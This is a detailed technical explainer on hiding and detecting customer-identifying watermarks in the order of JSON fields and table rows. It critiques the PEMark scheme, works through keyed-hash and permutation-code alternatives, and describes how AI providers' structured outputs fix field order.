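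A year later, the same researchers built a detector that needs no history of the page. The detector, described in Sedeeq, Coenen and Lisitsa's *Attribute Permutation Steganography Detection using Attribute Position Changes Count*, goes through a page from top to bottom and counts how often an attribute's position changes from one tag to the next that contains it. One attribute came second in all nine of its tags, so its count was zero. Hiding a message in the page raised that count to seven. A classifier, a program that learns from examples, then uses the counts for five attributes to tell marked pages from clean ones.

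They downloaded 74 home pages and hid text in half of them. They did this with three methods, Deogol and two by other researchers, and tried three types of classifier on each. They divided the pages into ten parts and tested each classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. The table gives the range of accuracy over the three classifiers. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

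| Hiding method | Position changes (2017) | Standard deviation (2016) | Polak and Kotulski's W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deogol | 91–93% | 75–78% | 62–75% |
| Huang and colleagues | 89–93% | 68–75% | 47–51% |
| Shen and Zhao | 94–96% | 58–61% | 44–52% |

The new detector was wrong about three to eight of the 74 pages. Sedeeq and colleagues suggest that the older measures did badly because they are suited to monitoring one page over time, although Polak and Kotulski had also applied theirs to single pages.

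Even 96% accuracy would be too low for searching the web. If one page in a thousand carried a message and the detector judged 96% of both marked and clean pages correctly, it would raise about forty false alarms for every message it found. A customer who suspects his data provider has an easier task because he has many records from one source, and software usually writes the fields of such records in the same order. If the order changes from record to record for no visible reason, he has good grounds for suspicion.

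A provider can avoid this by using the same order in all of a customer's records and a different order for each customer. W and the number of position changes are then both zero, as in unmarked data. The customer could still discover the mark by comparing their records with another customer's, or with published examples that use a different order. A thousand records also carry no more information than one. With ten fields, that is still enough to distinguish 3.6 million customers, whereas the sender of a secret message needs a new order for every symbol.

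### The order that software leaves by itself

The habits that expose a hidden message can also be evidence of where a document came from, even without a planted mark. If a designer or program usually writes attributes in a particular order, an investigator could compare a document of unknown origin with samples from known sources. Polak and Kotulski did not try to identify authors this way, but their results suggest that it could work for a page by one person, which tends to have a consistent order, and would be harder for a news site, which mixes the habits of several people.

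Such a passive trace needs no preparation, so it can be present in files published long before anyone thought of tracing them. But it can only point to the person or software that wrote the file. Authors may also share habits, especially if they use the same program.

The provider with twenty customers could use the natural field order to support the claim that a leaked record came from his server, but not to show which customer leaked it, because all twenty received the same order. Planting a different order for each customer can show who leaked the record, but it overwrites the natural order. Sorting the fields alphabetically removes both kinds of evidence.

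## Has field-order marking been tested on JSON from real APIs?

Zhou and colleagues passed responses from three public APIs, two of them run by AI companies, through their gateway to measure how much delay the marking added and check that the responses remained usable. They tested the marks against attacks only in API-style JSON records that they had constructed from anonymised power-industry data.

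### How PEMark marks a response

The gateway marks each response in three steps:

1. It cuts the top-level fields of the JSON object into groups of equal size. Any fields left over at the end stay in their original order and carry no mark.
2. It converts the customer's identifier, a binary number, into the digits of a Lehmer code.
3. It arranges the fields of every group according to these digits, with alphabetical order as the baseline. Each group therefore carries the whole identifier.

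To read the mark, the provider cuts the leaked copy into groups of the same size and decodes each complete group. A vote across the groups then determines each bit of the identifier.

Suppose a record has six fields, b to g, in two groups of three. Three fields have six possible orders, enough for a two-bit identifier. Customer 3, or 11 in binary, has the digits 1 and 1, so the gateway writes the first group as c, d, b and the second as f, g, e. The reader recovers 3 from each group.

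Smaller groups provide more votes but can hold only shorter identifiers. A 64-bit identifier needs groups of 21 fields, so a 200-field record has nine groups, a 100-field record has four and a 50-field record has two. One of Zhou and colleagues' formulas sets the upper limit of each digit one too low, although they give the right limit for the Lehmer code a few lines later.

### What the attacks did to the mark

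Zhou and colleagues attacked records of 50, 100 and 200 fields. They deleted fields at random, changed their values or added new ones, up to half the original number of fields. They repeated each experiment ten times and measured similarity, the share of the identifier's bits they recovered correctly.

The similarity stayed above 94% when less than 15% of the fields were deleted. It fell to 71–83% at 30% deletion and to 49–60% at 50% deletion. Guessing each bit at random would give 50%, so deleting half the fields removed almost all of the mark.

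Reading 94% of the bits correctly leaves about four wrong in a 64-bit identifier, and the method has no error correction to repair them. A provider with a list of customers could still look for the closest identifier. If the identifiers are random, an innocent customer's will match the reading in about 32 bits, so a match of 60 bits is convincing. After 50% deletion, the best average Zhou and colleagues report corresponds to about 39 matching bits. An innocent customer's identifier would match at least that well about one time in twenty, so among nineteen innocent customers, at least one probably would.

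As expected, changing values had no effect, and the similarity stayed at 100%. Adding fields also left it at 100%, which is more surprising.

### The schemes it was compared with

Zhou and colleagues ran the same attacks on three other schemes. The table shows the similarity at 50% attack strength, but the ranges for PhiMark may also cover weaker attacks.

| Scheme | Fields deleted | Values changed | Fields added |
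|---|---|---|---|
| PEMark | 49–60% | 100% | 100% |
| He's method | 47–62% | 79–83% | 69–77% |
| PhiMark | 75–97% | 71–97% | 72–98% |
| Zhao and colleagues | above 91% | above 91% | 82–85% |

*Robust Soliton Distribution-Based Zero-Watermarking for Semi-Structured Power Data* (Zhao, Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the last scheme, a zero-watermark, which leaves the data unchanged. The owner extracts a sequence of features from some of the fields, adds error-correcting codes, and combines the sequence with the mark. He then stores the result with a trusted third party and needs it to read the mark. PhiMark, a database scheme by Ji, Peng and colleagues (2026), also leaves the data unchanged, and Zhou and colleagues put it in the same class.

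These two schemes survive deletion much better than PEMark, but they can't be used to find which of the provider's twenty customers leaked the data. Because the schemes leave the data unchanged, all twenty customers receive identical copies. Even if the provider stored a separate zero-watermark for each customer, the leaked copy would match all twenty equally well.

The method by He and colleagues changes field values, so it could give each customer a different copy. Zhou and colleagues conclude that PEMark copes better with deletion because its results fluctuate less, but at 50% deletion both methods are close to guessing. It is also unclear which method they compared with PEMark. They cite a database scheme by Hu, Zhao and Zheng, but their description better fits a JSON scheme elsewhere in their reference list, whose first author is He.

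### How long were the marks?

Zhou and colleagues do not state how many bits the identifiers in the attack tests had, but it is very unlikely to have been 64, the length they use as an example. At that length, a record of 50 fields has two groups of 21 and eight fields left over. Deleting five fields at random removes at least one field from each group in 89% of cases. A damaged group gives a largely random number, because its remaining fields no longer have the positions the code expects. The average similarity should therefore be a few points above 50%, but they report more than 94%.

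Much shorter identifiers would fit the results better. Suppose each identifier had six bits and each group five fields. Suppose also that the reader still knew which fields belonged together, and that damaged groups voted at random. A rough calculation then gives:

| Fields deleted | Reported similarity | Calculated for 50 fields | Calculated for 200 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | above 94% | 98% | over 99% |
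| 30% | 71–83% | 68% | 85% |
| 50% | 49–60% | 53% | 57% |

Other lengths may fit as well, but if this explanation is roughly right, the tests show that PEMark can protect an identifier for up to 64 customers against light deletion in records with at least 50 fields. That would be enough for the provider with twenty customers. The tests would provide little evidence about the 64-bit identifiers that Li, Swarup and Jajodia recommend for fingerprints.

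The calculation also assumes that the reader can tell which fields originally formed a group, which the published reading procedure does not make possible. The reader divides the leaked copy into groups by counting fields from the start, so one deletion near the front moves the boundaries of all the later groups.

### Where the new fields landed

Adding a field near the front should do the same damage. In the six-field record of customer 3, a new field named a has very different effects depending on where it lands:

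| Position of the new field | First group | Second group | Left over | Numbers read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new field | c, d, b | f, g, e | none | 3 and 3 |
| At the end | c, d, b | f, g, e | a | 3 and 3 |
| At the front | a, c, d | b, f, g | e | 0 and 0 |

With the new field at the front, both groups happen to be in alphabetical order, so every vote goes to customer 0 and every bit of the identifier is wrong.

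Zhou and colleagues write that they added fields at random, but do not specify the positions. If all the new fields went to the end, a similarity of 100% would be expected. For instance, with groups of 21, adding 100 fields to the end of a 200-field record creates five extra groups, and the nine original groups still form the majority. This also fits their explanation that voting rejects false marks from new fields. This placement is an inference, but it is hard to see how the mark could survive so many insertions throughout the record when deletions throughout it destroy the mark.

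The result may still be useful, because many programs add new fields at the end. But someone who wants to remove the mark can add a field at the front. A designer could limit the damage by using a keyed hash of each field's name to assign it to a group, much as Li, Guo and Jajodia do with rows. A new field would then disturb at most one group, wherever it was added.

Zhou and colleagues did not test re-sorting. If someone sorts the whole record alphabetically, every group reads as zero, whatever the identifier was. The vote is again unanimous, so a provider who had assigned the number 0 to a real customer would accuse that customer.

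### Anyone can read the mark

Zhou and colleagues list the fixed alphabetical baseline as a limitation of their method, because an attacker who knows it can change particular fields to break the mark. Like Montañez, they suggest a secret baseline, but they leave it for future work.

A public baseline also lets an attacker forge marks. In the earlier example with four fields, customer 17 received the order c, d, b, a. If he swaps the last two fields, he gets c, d, a, b, which is customer 16's order. He can then publish the record so that customer 16 is blamed.

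Keeping the baseline order secret would stop someone who rearranges the fields from choosing which customer to frame, but with 24 customers and only 24 possible orders, any rearrangement would still point to another customer. Records with more fields offer more protection if the provider assigns each customer an order at random. With ten fields and a thousand customers, only about one order in 3,600 is in use, so a random rearrangement would rarely match a real customer.

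### What was new

Zhou and colleagues describe field order as largely overlooked and say they are the first to use it to watermark API responses. That claim is too broad if it covers hiding information in general, because Alrouh and colleagues had already used a similar set-up to hide messages in the order of XML elements.

The Lehmer code had also appeared in earlier watermarking work. *The blind detection for palette image watermarking without changing the color* (2015) describes how it can hide data in an image's palette, the numbered list of colours that the pixels refer to. If a program rearranges the palette and renumbers the pixels to match, the picture looks the same. In this kind of scheme, someone reading the watermark needs the original palette as a baseline. PEMark uses alphabetical order instead, which they can work out from the leaked copy.

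Zhou and colleagues combined these ideas into a system for tracing leaks and measured how deleting fields affects the mark. These tests are an advance on the earlier work, though important details are missing.

### The tests with OpenAI, DeepSeek and GitHub

Embedding or reading a mark took between 0.22 and 0.65 milliseconds on the constructed records. On the real services, the delay was about 20 milliseconds per request, or 2–4% of the response time, so most of it probably came from sending the response through the gateway rather than from the reordering.

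In these tests, Zhou and colleagues asked the two AI services, OpenAI and DeepSeek, for their lists of available models, which are ordinary database-style responses and not AI-generated answers. Each response has only two top-level fields, `data` and `object`, according to OpenAI's *List models* and DeepSeek's *Lists Models*. The third request, to the software platform GitHub, returned a user profile. The example in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for users* has 32 top-level fields.

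| Service | Normal response time | With PEMark | Top-level fields | Groups of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 934 ms | 952 ms | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 543 ms | 563 ms | 2 | 0 |
| GitHub | 703 ms | 723 ms | 32 | 1 |

The OpenAI and DeepSeek responses each have only two fields, so field order can distinguish only two customers. It also can't show whether a response is watermarked. OpenAI's documentation puts `data` first and DeepSeek's puts `object` first, so PEMark's decoder would read 0 from one and 1 from the other even if neither had a watermark.

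The GitHub profile has enough fields for only one group carrying a 64-bit identifier, with 11 fields left over, so there is no second group to help correct errors. If someone deletes one field at random, the chance that it belongs to the marked group is about two in three.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nested objects, which PEMark ignores, have more room for marks. In DeepSeek's current documentation, each model's entry has ten fields, which can be ordered in enough ways to distinguish about 3.6 million customers. OpenAI's entries have four fields, with 24 possible orders. A scheme that used these nested objects could distinguish many more customers with the same responses, and could repeat the mark in every model's entry.

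### Adding fake fields

Zhou and colleagues propose adding fake fields when a response has too few. A model list with two real fields would need 19 fake ones to carry a 64-bit identifier. The real values would stay the same, but most of the fields the customer receives would be fake. This conflicts with their statement that "Clients get the same data and work as before."

Fake fields could also cause errors in software that accepts only the fields it expects. They would be easy to find because the companies publish lists of the real ones. A customer who deleted all 19 would be left with two fields and at most one bit of the mark. Zhou and colleagues don't report testing whether the mark survives when fake fields are deleted. They also don't say whether they added fake fields to the model lists or marked those lists with a very short identifier.

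### A generated answer

A response that contains an AI model's answer has more top-level fields than a model list. The example in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* has seven, including an identifier, the model's name, the time and a count of the text processed. Their order could distinguish 5,040 customers. The documentation lists ten possible fields, less than half of the 21 needed for a 64-bit identifier. OpenAI lists 39 top-level fields for its newer Responses interface, and a response containing at least 21 of them could carry one such identifier.

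But these fields only surround the answer. In the chat example, the answer is a string named `content`, inside an object named `message`, inside an array named `choices`. PEMark would reorder the surrounding fields and leave the answer unchanged. An application normally extracts the answer and has little reason to keep the rest, so a leaked answer would usually carry no mark.

The same applies to a structured output, because its JSON is written inside that string. A gateway would have to read the string as a separate JSON object, rearrange its fields and write it back. Streaming makes this harder because OpenAI can send an answer as a series of small objects, each with a piece of the text. The gateway would have to wait for the whole answer before rearranging the fields, so the customer would no longer see the text as it arrives.

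## How much deletion can an order watermark survive?

How much deletion an order watermark can survive depends mostly on how the provider reads the mark. In the earlier example with four fields, customer 17 received the order c, d, b, a. If he deletes b before publishing the record, the leaked copy has the order c, d, a. Whole-order decoding treats this as a complete record of three fields. In the alphabetical list of those three, one field comes before c, and one comes before d once c is removed, so the result is 1·2! + 1·1! = 3 and the provider would accuse customer 3.

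However, customer 3 received a, c, d, b. Without b, his copy would have the order a, c, d, which doesn't match the leak. Only four of the 24 possible orders do match, because b can have stood in only four places:

| Customer | Order sent | Order without b |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | b, c, d, a | c, d, a |
| 15 | c, b, d, a | c, d, a |
| 16 | c, d, a, b | c, d, a |
| 17 | c, d, b, a | c, d, a |

The leaked copy still rules out 20 of the 24 customers. The full order held 4.6 bits, and the order of the three remaining fields holds 2.6. Whole-order decoding gives the wrong answer because it needs every field.

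### Testing the fields that remain

A simpler test is relative-order detection, which checks, for each customer, whether the remaining fields are still in the order that customer received. *RMCW* (2026) proposes a similar idea for watermarking text written by language models. Deleting a word shifts all the later ones, so the RMCW detector looks for local patterns that would be unlikely in unmarked text instead of trying to recover the whole embedded code.

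A provider who has kept a list of the orders he sent can use relative-order detection on any of them. He can also do without the list by computing the orders with a keyed hash. For each field, he hashes the secret key, the customer's identifier and the field's name together, and then sorts the fields from the lowest hash to the highest. In the following example, the hashes are small numbers to keep it readable:

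| Field | Hash for customer A | Hash for customer B |
|---|---|---|
| city | 12 | 70 |
| founded | 81 | 25 |
| name | 47 | 9 |
| phone | 30 | 93 |
| postcode | 66 | 58 |

Customer A receives the fields in the order city, phone, name, postcode, founded. Customer B receives them in the order name, founded, postcode, city, phone. If a leaked copy contains only phone, name and founded, in that order, the provider looks up each customer's hashes for those three fields. Customer A's are 30, 47 and 81, which rise as expected. Customer B's are 93, 9 and 25, which don't, so the provider rules out customer B.

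The field-order mark survives deletion because the order of any two fields depends only on their own hashes, so deleting a third field cannot change it. The row-order mark of Khanduja and colleagues survives deletion for the same reason.

The provider has to test every customer, but this takes little computing. Each test can stop as soon as one hash is lower than the one before it, which for an innocent customer happens after about 2.7 hashes on average. Testing a million customers therefore takes about 2.7 million hashes, which an ordinary computer can calculate in seconds.

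### How many fields have to survive

If the leaker has only deleted fields, the remaining fields always match his own order. They may also match an innocent customer's order by chance. The m remaining fields have m! possible orders, and an innocent customer's hashes are equally likely to produce any of them, so the probability of a chance match is 1/m!. This holds whichever fields the leaker keeps, as long as he knows neither the secret key nor another customer's order.

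Multiplying this probability by the number of innocent customers gives the expected number of false matches:

| Fields remaining | 20 customers | 1,000 customers | 1,000,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 42 | 42,000 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 1.4 | 1,400 |
| 8 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.000005 | 0.0003 | 0.28 |
| 13 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.0002 |

If the provider has a million customers and 13 fields remain, a match is strong evidence. With ten fields, there is about a 24% chance that at least one innocent customer also matches. With eight, about 26 customers match, which may help an investigation but isn't enough to accuse any one of them.

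These figures are calculated, not measured. Zhou and colleagues tested only whole-order decoding, and their similarity scores fell close to guessing when they deleted half the fields. If they had sorted all the fields of a 50-field record by a keyed hash, the same deletion would have left 25 fields still in sorted order. Twenty-five fields have about 10^25 possible orders, far more than the provider needs for a million customers.

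The number of remaining fields therefore matters more than the share deleted. The GitHub user profile has 32 top-level fields, so a leaker could delete 19 and still leave the 13 needed. A ten-field record has too few even before any deletion. The method also works for rows if the provider hashes each row's primary key instead of the field name. Any 13 rows from a table of 100,000 would then be enough, unless someone had sorted them.

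Sorting all of a record's fields alphabetically makes whole-order decoding attribute it to customer 0. Relative-order detection, in contrast, would usually find no match if 13 fields remained. With eight fields and a million customers, about 25 innocent customers would match, but the leaker probably would not.

### Combining several responses

Leaks often contain more than one response. Suppose the provider finds five leaked responses with five fields each, all from the same customer. If it gave that customer a new field order each time, the five responses have 120^5 possible combinations of orders, or about 25 billion, and the expected number of false matches among a million customers is 0.00004. If it always used the same order, the extra responses add no information because there are still only 120 possibilities, and about 8,300 innocent customers match.

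Changing the order from one response to the next can make up for very heavy deletion. If only two fields remain in a response, their order rules out only about half the customers. Thirty such responses have 2^30 possible combinations of orders, about a billion, so the expected number of false matches among a million customers is about 0.001. The test no longer works if only one field remains in each response, because a single field has no order.

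To vary the order, the provider can add a value from the record to the hash, such as the company's serial number. But the provider needs the same value to repeat the calculation when checking a leaked copy. If the leaker deletes the serial number, the provider may be able to look it up in its own database using the company's name or address. Otherwise it has to try every possible serial number, which gives innocent customers many more chances to match by accident.

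For example, suppose each of the five responses could belong to any of 100 companies. An innocent customer has a 57% chance of matching one response under at least one of the 100 serial numbers, and a 6% chance of matching all five. Among a million customers, this would produce about 59,000 false matches. The provider would do better with a fixed order, which would produce only 8,300.

A changed value causes the same problem if the order depends on it.

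Varying the order also makes the mark easier to notice. A provider can compromise by using one fixed order for each type of response. A customer would then see one order in all company records and another in all invoices. A leak containing both types would provide more evidence than a leak containing only one.

### Fields that someone adds or renames

The provider knows which field names it sent, so it can recognise a new field, such as `downloaded_at`, and ignore it wherever it appears. Unlike PEMark, this test therefore still works when someone adds a field at the front.

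A renamed field looks like a deletion and an insertion. If someone changes `phone` to `tel`, the provider can ignore `tel` and test the other fields, which leaves one fewer field to test. If the provider's records show that the value of `tel` is the phone number it sent, it can use the hash for `phone` and keep the field in the test. The same approach works when a program renames every field by a simple rule, such as changing `companyName` to `company_name`.

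Someone could also delete the original `city` field and add a new one with the same name at the end. The provider can't distinguish this from moving the field, and therefore needs a test that allows for some movement.

### Fields that someone moves

Exact matching fails if the leaker moves even one field. Suppose he receives the fields in the order city, phone, name, postcode, founded, and moves name to the front to make the record easier to read. This reverses two pairs, name with city and name with phone, but the other eight pairs keep their original order.

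A rank-correlation test counts such reversed pairs, which mathematicians call inversions. With k inversions among m fields, a common measure known as Kendall's tau is:

τ = 1 − 4k / (m(m − 1))

τ is 1 when the order is exactly as expected, −1 when it is fully reversed, and about 0 on average for a random order. In the example, k is 2 and m is 5, so τ is 0.6.

To judge this result, the provider needs to know how often a random order would match as well. Michigan State University's course notes *MTH 481 Inversions* explain how to count the orders with a given number of inversions. Inserting the nth item into an order of the first n − 1 items creates no inversions if it goes at the end, one if it goes one place earlier, and so on up to n − 1 at the front, so the counts for n items follow from those for n − 1. For five items, one order has no inversions, four have one and nine have two. So 14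 of the 120 orders have at most two, and an innocent customer has about a 1 in 9 chance of matching as well as the leaker in the example.

The number of inversions can be large even when the change is small. Moving one field from the front of a ten-field record to the end creates nine inversions, and about one random order in 120 has nine or fewer. Farnoud, Skachek and Milenkovic (2012) discuss the same problem for flash memory in *Error-Correction in Flash Memories via Codes in the Ulam Metric*. Flash memory stores data as electric charge in small cells, and some designs use only the ranking of the charges. If the cell ranked second leaks enough charge to drop to eighth place, it falls below six others. They count this as one error because only one cell has failed.

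Their measure is the Ulam distance, the smallest number of items that someone has to move to a new position to turn one order into another. It equals the number of items minus the length of the longest sequence that both orders share. In the example, city, phone, postcode and founded keep their relative order, so the distance is 5 − 4 = 1.

The next table gives the probability that a random order passes each test. The inversion counts for up to nine items come from *Triangle of Mahonian numbers T(n,k)* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and the rule from the course notes extends them to ten. The figures for moved fields come from OEIS entry A214152, which counts the orders that contain an increasing subsequence of at least a given length.

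| Change allowed | 5 fields | 8 fields | 10 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 120 | 1 in 40,320 | 1 in 3,628,800 |
| 1 inversion | 1 in 24 | 1 in 5,040 | 1 in 362,880 |
| Up to 3 inversions | 1 in 4 | 1 in 363 | 1 in 17,363 |
| Up to 5 inversions | 1 in 1.7 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 2,113 |
| 1 field moved any distance | 1 in 7 | 1 in 806 | 1 in 44,254 |
| Up to 2 fields moved | 1 in 1.5 | 1 in 45 | 1 in 1,394 |

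The inversion test works better when several fields have shifted slightly, and the Ulam distance when one field has moved far. The provider should choose a test before seeing the results, because each extra test makes it more likely that an innocent customer will match.

With five fields, neither test is much use unless the provider has several responses. With 13, the provider can tolerate some changes in order. Allowing for one moved field raises the expected number of false matches among a million customers from 0.0002 to 0.02. No test will help if someone has thoroughly shuffled all the fields.

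### Orders that stay different after a deletion

A keyed hash assigns orders at random, so two customers may receive orders that differ only in the position of one field. If the leaker deletes that field, the two copies become identical. The provider can prevent this by choosing orders that still differ after a leaker deletes any one field.

A permutation code is a chosen set of orders. It corrects t deletions if no two of its orders can become the same after the loss of up to t items. Gabrys, Yaakobi and colleagues (2016) prove in *Codes Correcting Erasures and Deletions for Rank Modulation* that this holds exactly when every two orders are at a Ulam distance of at least t + 1. Zhou and colleagues suggest error-correcting codes as a future remedy for deletion, but don't say which kind. Permutation codes suit the problem because each order contains every item exactly once, as a JSON object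 should contain each field name.

For a single deletion, the best codes are easy to build. Levenshtein (1991) divided all the orders of n items into such codes in *Perfect codes in the metric of deletions and insertions*. Gao and Shum (2024) describe his construction and give fast ways to use it in *Efficient encoding and decoding algorithm...*. The provider numbers the steps from each field to the next, adds up the numbers of the steps that go forward in the alphabet, and takes the remainder after dividing the sum by n. All the orders with the same remainder form one code.

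The four orders that matched the leaked copy c, d, a show how this helps:

| Customer | Order sent | Forward steps | Sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | b, c, d, a | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 | c, b, d, a | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | c, d, a, b | 1 and 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 17 | c, d, b, a | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each has a different remainder. If the provider had given customers only orders with remainder 1, the leaked copy could have come only from customer 17.

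Gao and Shum list the six orders of four items with remainder 2. In letters, they are abcd, dacb, dbca, cadb, cbda and badc. Deleting the same letter from all six always leaves six different orders of the other three. Using only these orders, the provider can serve six customers with a four-field record instead of 24.

No code could do better, because three remaining fields have only six orders. Farnoud and colleagues prove that, in general, a code that corrects t deletions from n fields has at most (n − t)! orders. Protecting against one deletion therefore reduces capacity as much as removing one field from the record. With ten fields, the number of customers the watermark can distinguish falls from 3,628,800 to 362,880.

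This trade-off is worthwhile for the provider with twenty customers. A five-field record has 24 orders with the same remainder, so each customer can have a different one. Whichever field the leaker deletes, only one customer matches. If a keyed hash assigned the orders instead, an average of 0.8 innocent customers would also match. If the leaker deletes two fields, the code no longer identifies him, but at most four customers match.

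The provider can also keep the code secret by replacing alphabetical order with a secret baseline order, as Montañez suggests for the Lehmer code. This doesn't weaken the code, because Farnoud and colleagues show that relabelling the items leaves the Ulam distance between any two orders unchanged.

### The cost of correcting more deletions

For two or more deletions, nobody knows in general how large the best code is. According to Gentle (2022), in *On Perfect Sequence Covering Arrays*, a code would have the largest possible size if every sequence of the surviving items occurred in exactly one of its orders. Yuster (2020), in *Perfect sequence covering arrays*, notes that this is always possible in two cases. In Levenshtein's case, all items but one survive. In the other, only two survive, and the code consists of an order and its reverse. This code can distinguish two customers by any two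 surviving fields.

Between these cases, a simple procedure gives a minimum size. The provider picks any order and crosses out all those too close to it, then picks another from what remains, and continues until none are left. For ten fields and two deletions, each choice crosses out at most 2,603 orders, including itself. Since there are 3,628,800 orders in total, he can pick at least 1,395. The same calculation for other numbers of deletions gives:

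| Deletions corrected in a ten-field record | Orders certainly available | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,628,800 | 3,628,800 |
| 1 | 362,880 | 362,880 |
| 2 | 1,395 | 40,320 |
| 3 | 89 | 5,040 |
| 4 | 11 | 720 |

A provider with twenty customers can always identify the customer after any three of ten fields are deleted. With a thousand customers, the provider can guarantee this for any two deletions. Larger codes may exist, but the provider would need to find one.

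Recent research mostly concerns much longer sequences. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Permutation and Multi-permutation Codes Correcting Multiple Deletions*, show that a code can correct t deletions from a sequence of n items with a redundancy, or loss of capacity, of about (3t − 1)·log₂(n) bits. For long sequences, any such code must lose at least t·log₂(n) bits. The first formula omits terms that matter less as n grows. If we ignore those terms for ten fields, the formula gives a loss of 16.6 bits for two deletions, which leaves 5.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 36 customers. For three deletions it gives a loss of 26.6 bits, more than the record can hold. The crossing-out procedure does better in both cases.

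In *Order-Optimal Systematic Permutation Codes for Correcting t Deletions*, Wu, Bui and colleagues (2026) keep the original items in order and insert extra ones, whose positions hold the information needed to repair a deletion. In a JSON object, the extra items would have to be additional fields. Correcting one deletion takes three extra fields, and correcting t deletions in general takes 4t, so a ten-field record would need eight more fields to survive the loss of any two.

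These would have the same disadvantages as the fake fields that Zhou and colleagues propose. A customer who recognised all eight could delete them, and the code is designed to repair only two. Wu and colleagues also prove their results only for sufficiently long sequences, so they do not guarantee that the method works for ten fields.

When a record has many fields, the provider hardly needs a code. If thirteen fields chosen at random from a hundred survive, their order will almost certainly identify one customer among a million, even though the hash isn't designed to keep the customers' orders far apart. Codes are most useful for short records with few customers, where chance matches are common and the provider can compute a suitable set of orders in advance.

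### When the field names are lost

So far, the remaining fields have kept their names, or the provider has been able to work them out. Gabrys and colleagues distinguish this from a harder case in which only the items' ranks are left. They compare it to a race: if the judges disqualify a runner, everyone who finished behind him moves up one place. They also distinguish an erasure, which leaves a visible gap, from a deletion, which does not. Their example is the order 5, 3, 2, 4, 1, from which the 2 is lost:

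| What remains | Gap visible | Gap not visible |
|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 5, 3, ?, 4, 1 | 5, 3, 4, 1 |
| Only the ranks | 4, 2, ?, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 3, 1 |

A deleted JSON field usually leaves no gap, and the other fields keep their names, as in the top right of the table. If someone blacks out a single name but leaves the field in place, the watermark loses no information. The provider can tell from c, d, ?, a that the missing name is b and read the number 17 as usual. Replacing a field's value with `null` leaves every name in place, so the provider doesn't even have to infer a missing one.

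Ranks alone contain much less information than field names. Wu and colleagues give an example that, written in letters, compares the orders a, c, b and b, c, a. If the last field is deleted from each, the names still distinguish a, c from b, c, but both have the ranks 1, 2.

Whole-order decoding makes this mistake even when the names are available. It converts c, d, a into the ranks 2, 3, 1 and decodes them as the number 3, ignoring that b is missing. The names narrow the 24 possible orders to four, but the ranks narrow them only to ten. For a ten-field record that has lost one field, the names leave 10 possible orders and the ranks leave 82.

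In practice, rows are more likely than fields to lose their identity. Suppose a provider marks the order of a table's rows and recognises them by serial number. A leaker deletes some rows and renumbers the rest from 1 upwards, in the order of their old numbers. If he leaves the rows in place, the provider can still tell how they ranked by old number, but not what the old numbers were. It can recover those numbers if other columns, such as names and addresses, still identify the rows.

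If the items don't keep their names after a deletion, the provider needs a code designed for ranks. Wu and colleagues use up to 7t − 1 extra items to correct t deletions of this kind, compared with 4t when the items keep their names. Their general proof also requires an impractically long sequence, about 1.7 quadrillion items for two deletions. A provider with an ordinary table would do better to identify the rows by their contents.

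## Is the field order of an AI system's output free to change?

Rearranging the fields of a finished JSON object doesn't change their values, but having an AI model write the fields in a different order may change what it writes in them.

### How a model writes JSON

A language model usually writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and what it has written so far. To make the output follow a schema, Anthropic uses a common technique called constrained decoding. As Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constrained Decoding*, the software gives every token that would break the schema a probability of zero at each step, then scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1 again.

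Suppose the model is writing the weather call with the fields `location` and `unit`. For the first field name, it gives `location` a probability of 60%, `unit` 30%, and everything else 10%. If the schema allows either order, the software removes only the last 10%, which leaves `location` with 67% and `unit` with 33%. If `location` must come first, the software also removes `unit`, so `location` is the only option left.

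The model writes a field's name before its value, so the value depends partly on the name, as *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) explains. The value also depends on every field the model has already written. For example, if `location` comes before `unit`, the model can use "New York" when it chooses between Fahrenheit and Celsius, but if `unit` comes first, it must choose based on the prompt alone.

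Allowing fields in any order makes constrained decoding harder, because the software must track which fields the model has already written. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finite table of rules prepared in advance can need at least 2^k states for an object with k required fields, which is 1,024 states for ten fields and more than a million for twenty. Several earlier tools avoid this problem by fixing the order, while DConstrain records the written fields during generation.

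### What the providers promise about order

OpenAI says its Structured Outputs feature writes fields in the same order as the schema. Google adopted the same rule for Gemini 2.5 and later models in November 2025 (*Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, 2025).

According to Google documentation quoted in the forum question *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, Gemini used to sort fields alphabetically by default. Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, tried 100 random schemas and got alphabetical output every time. A developer who tried to mark each recipient's copy by changing the field order in the schema would have received every copy in the same order, without the mark.

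Anthropic also keeps the schema's order, but puts required fields before optional ones. In its example, the schema lists `notes`, `name`, `email` and `age`, and only `name` and `email` are required, so the output order is `name`, `email`, `notes`, `age`.

This rule reduces the capacity of an order watermark. Two required and two optional fields have 2! × 2! = 4 possible orders instead of 24. With five of each, the number falls from 3,628,800 to 14,400. Developers can avoid the loss by making every field required, as they must with OpenAI's feature anyway. A field with no value can then be set to `null`.

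The field order may not always be reliable. One user complains in *Key Ordering Issue in OpenAI Structured Outputs* that the output ignored the schema's order. Another, in *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, found that the model followed the schema but suspected that OpenAI's testing page sometimes rearranged the schema when saving it. For Gemini, pub.dev's *propertyOrdering property* describes one software library's field-order setting as only a hint to the model. Anyone who marks outputs through the schema should therefore record the order they actually receive.

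Under these rules, the developer who writes the schema chooses the order. The JSON standard would allow a provider to rearrange the finished output for its own watermark, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would each break their own published rule by doing so.

### Changing the order before the model writes

Permuting the fields in the schema is the simplest way to add a watermark, because the model then produces the marked order directly and the output needs no further processing. But the field order can affect how well the model does its task.

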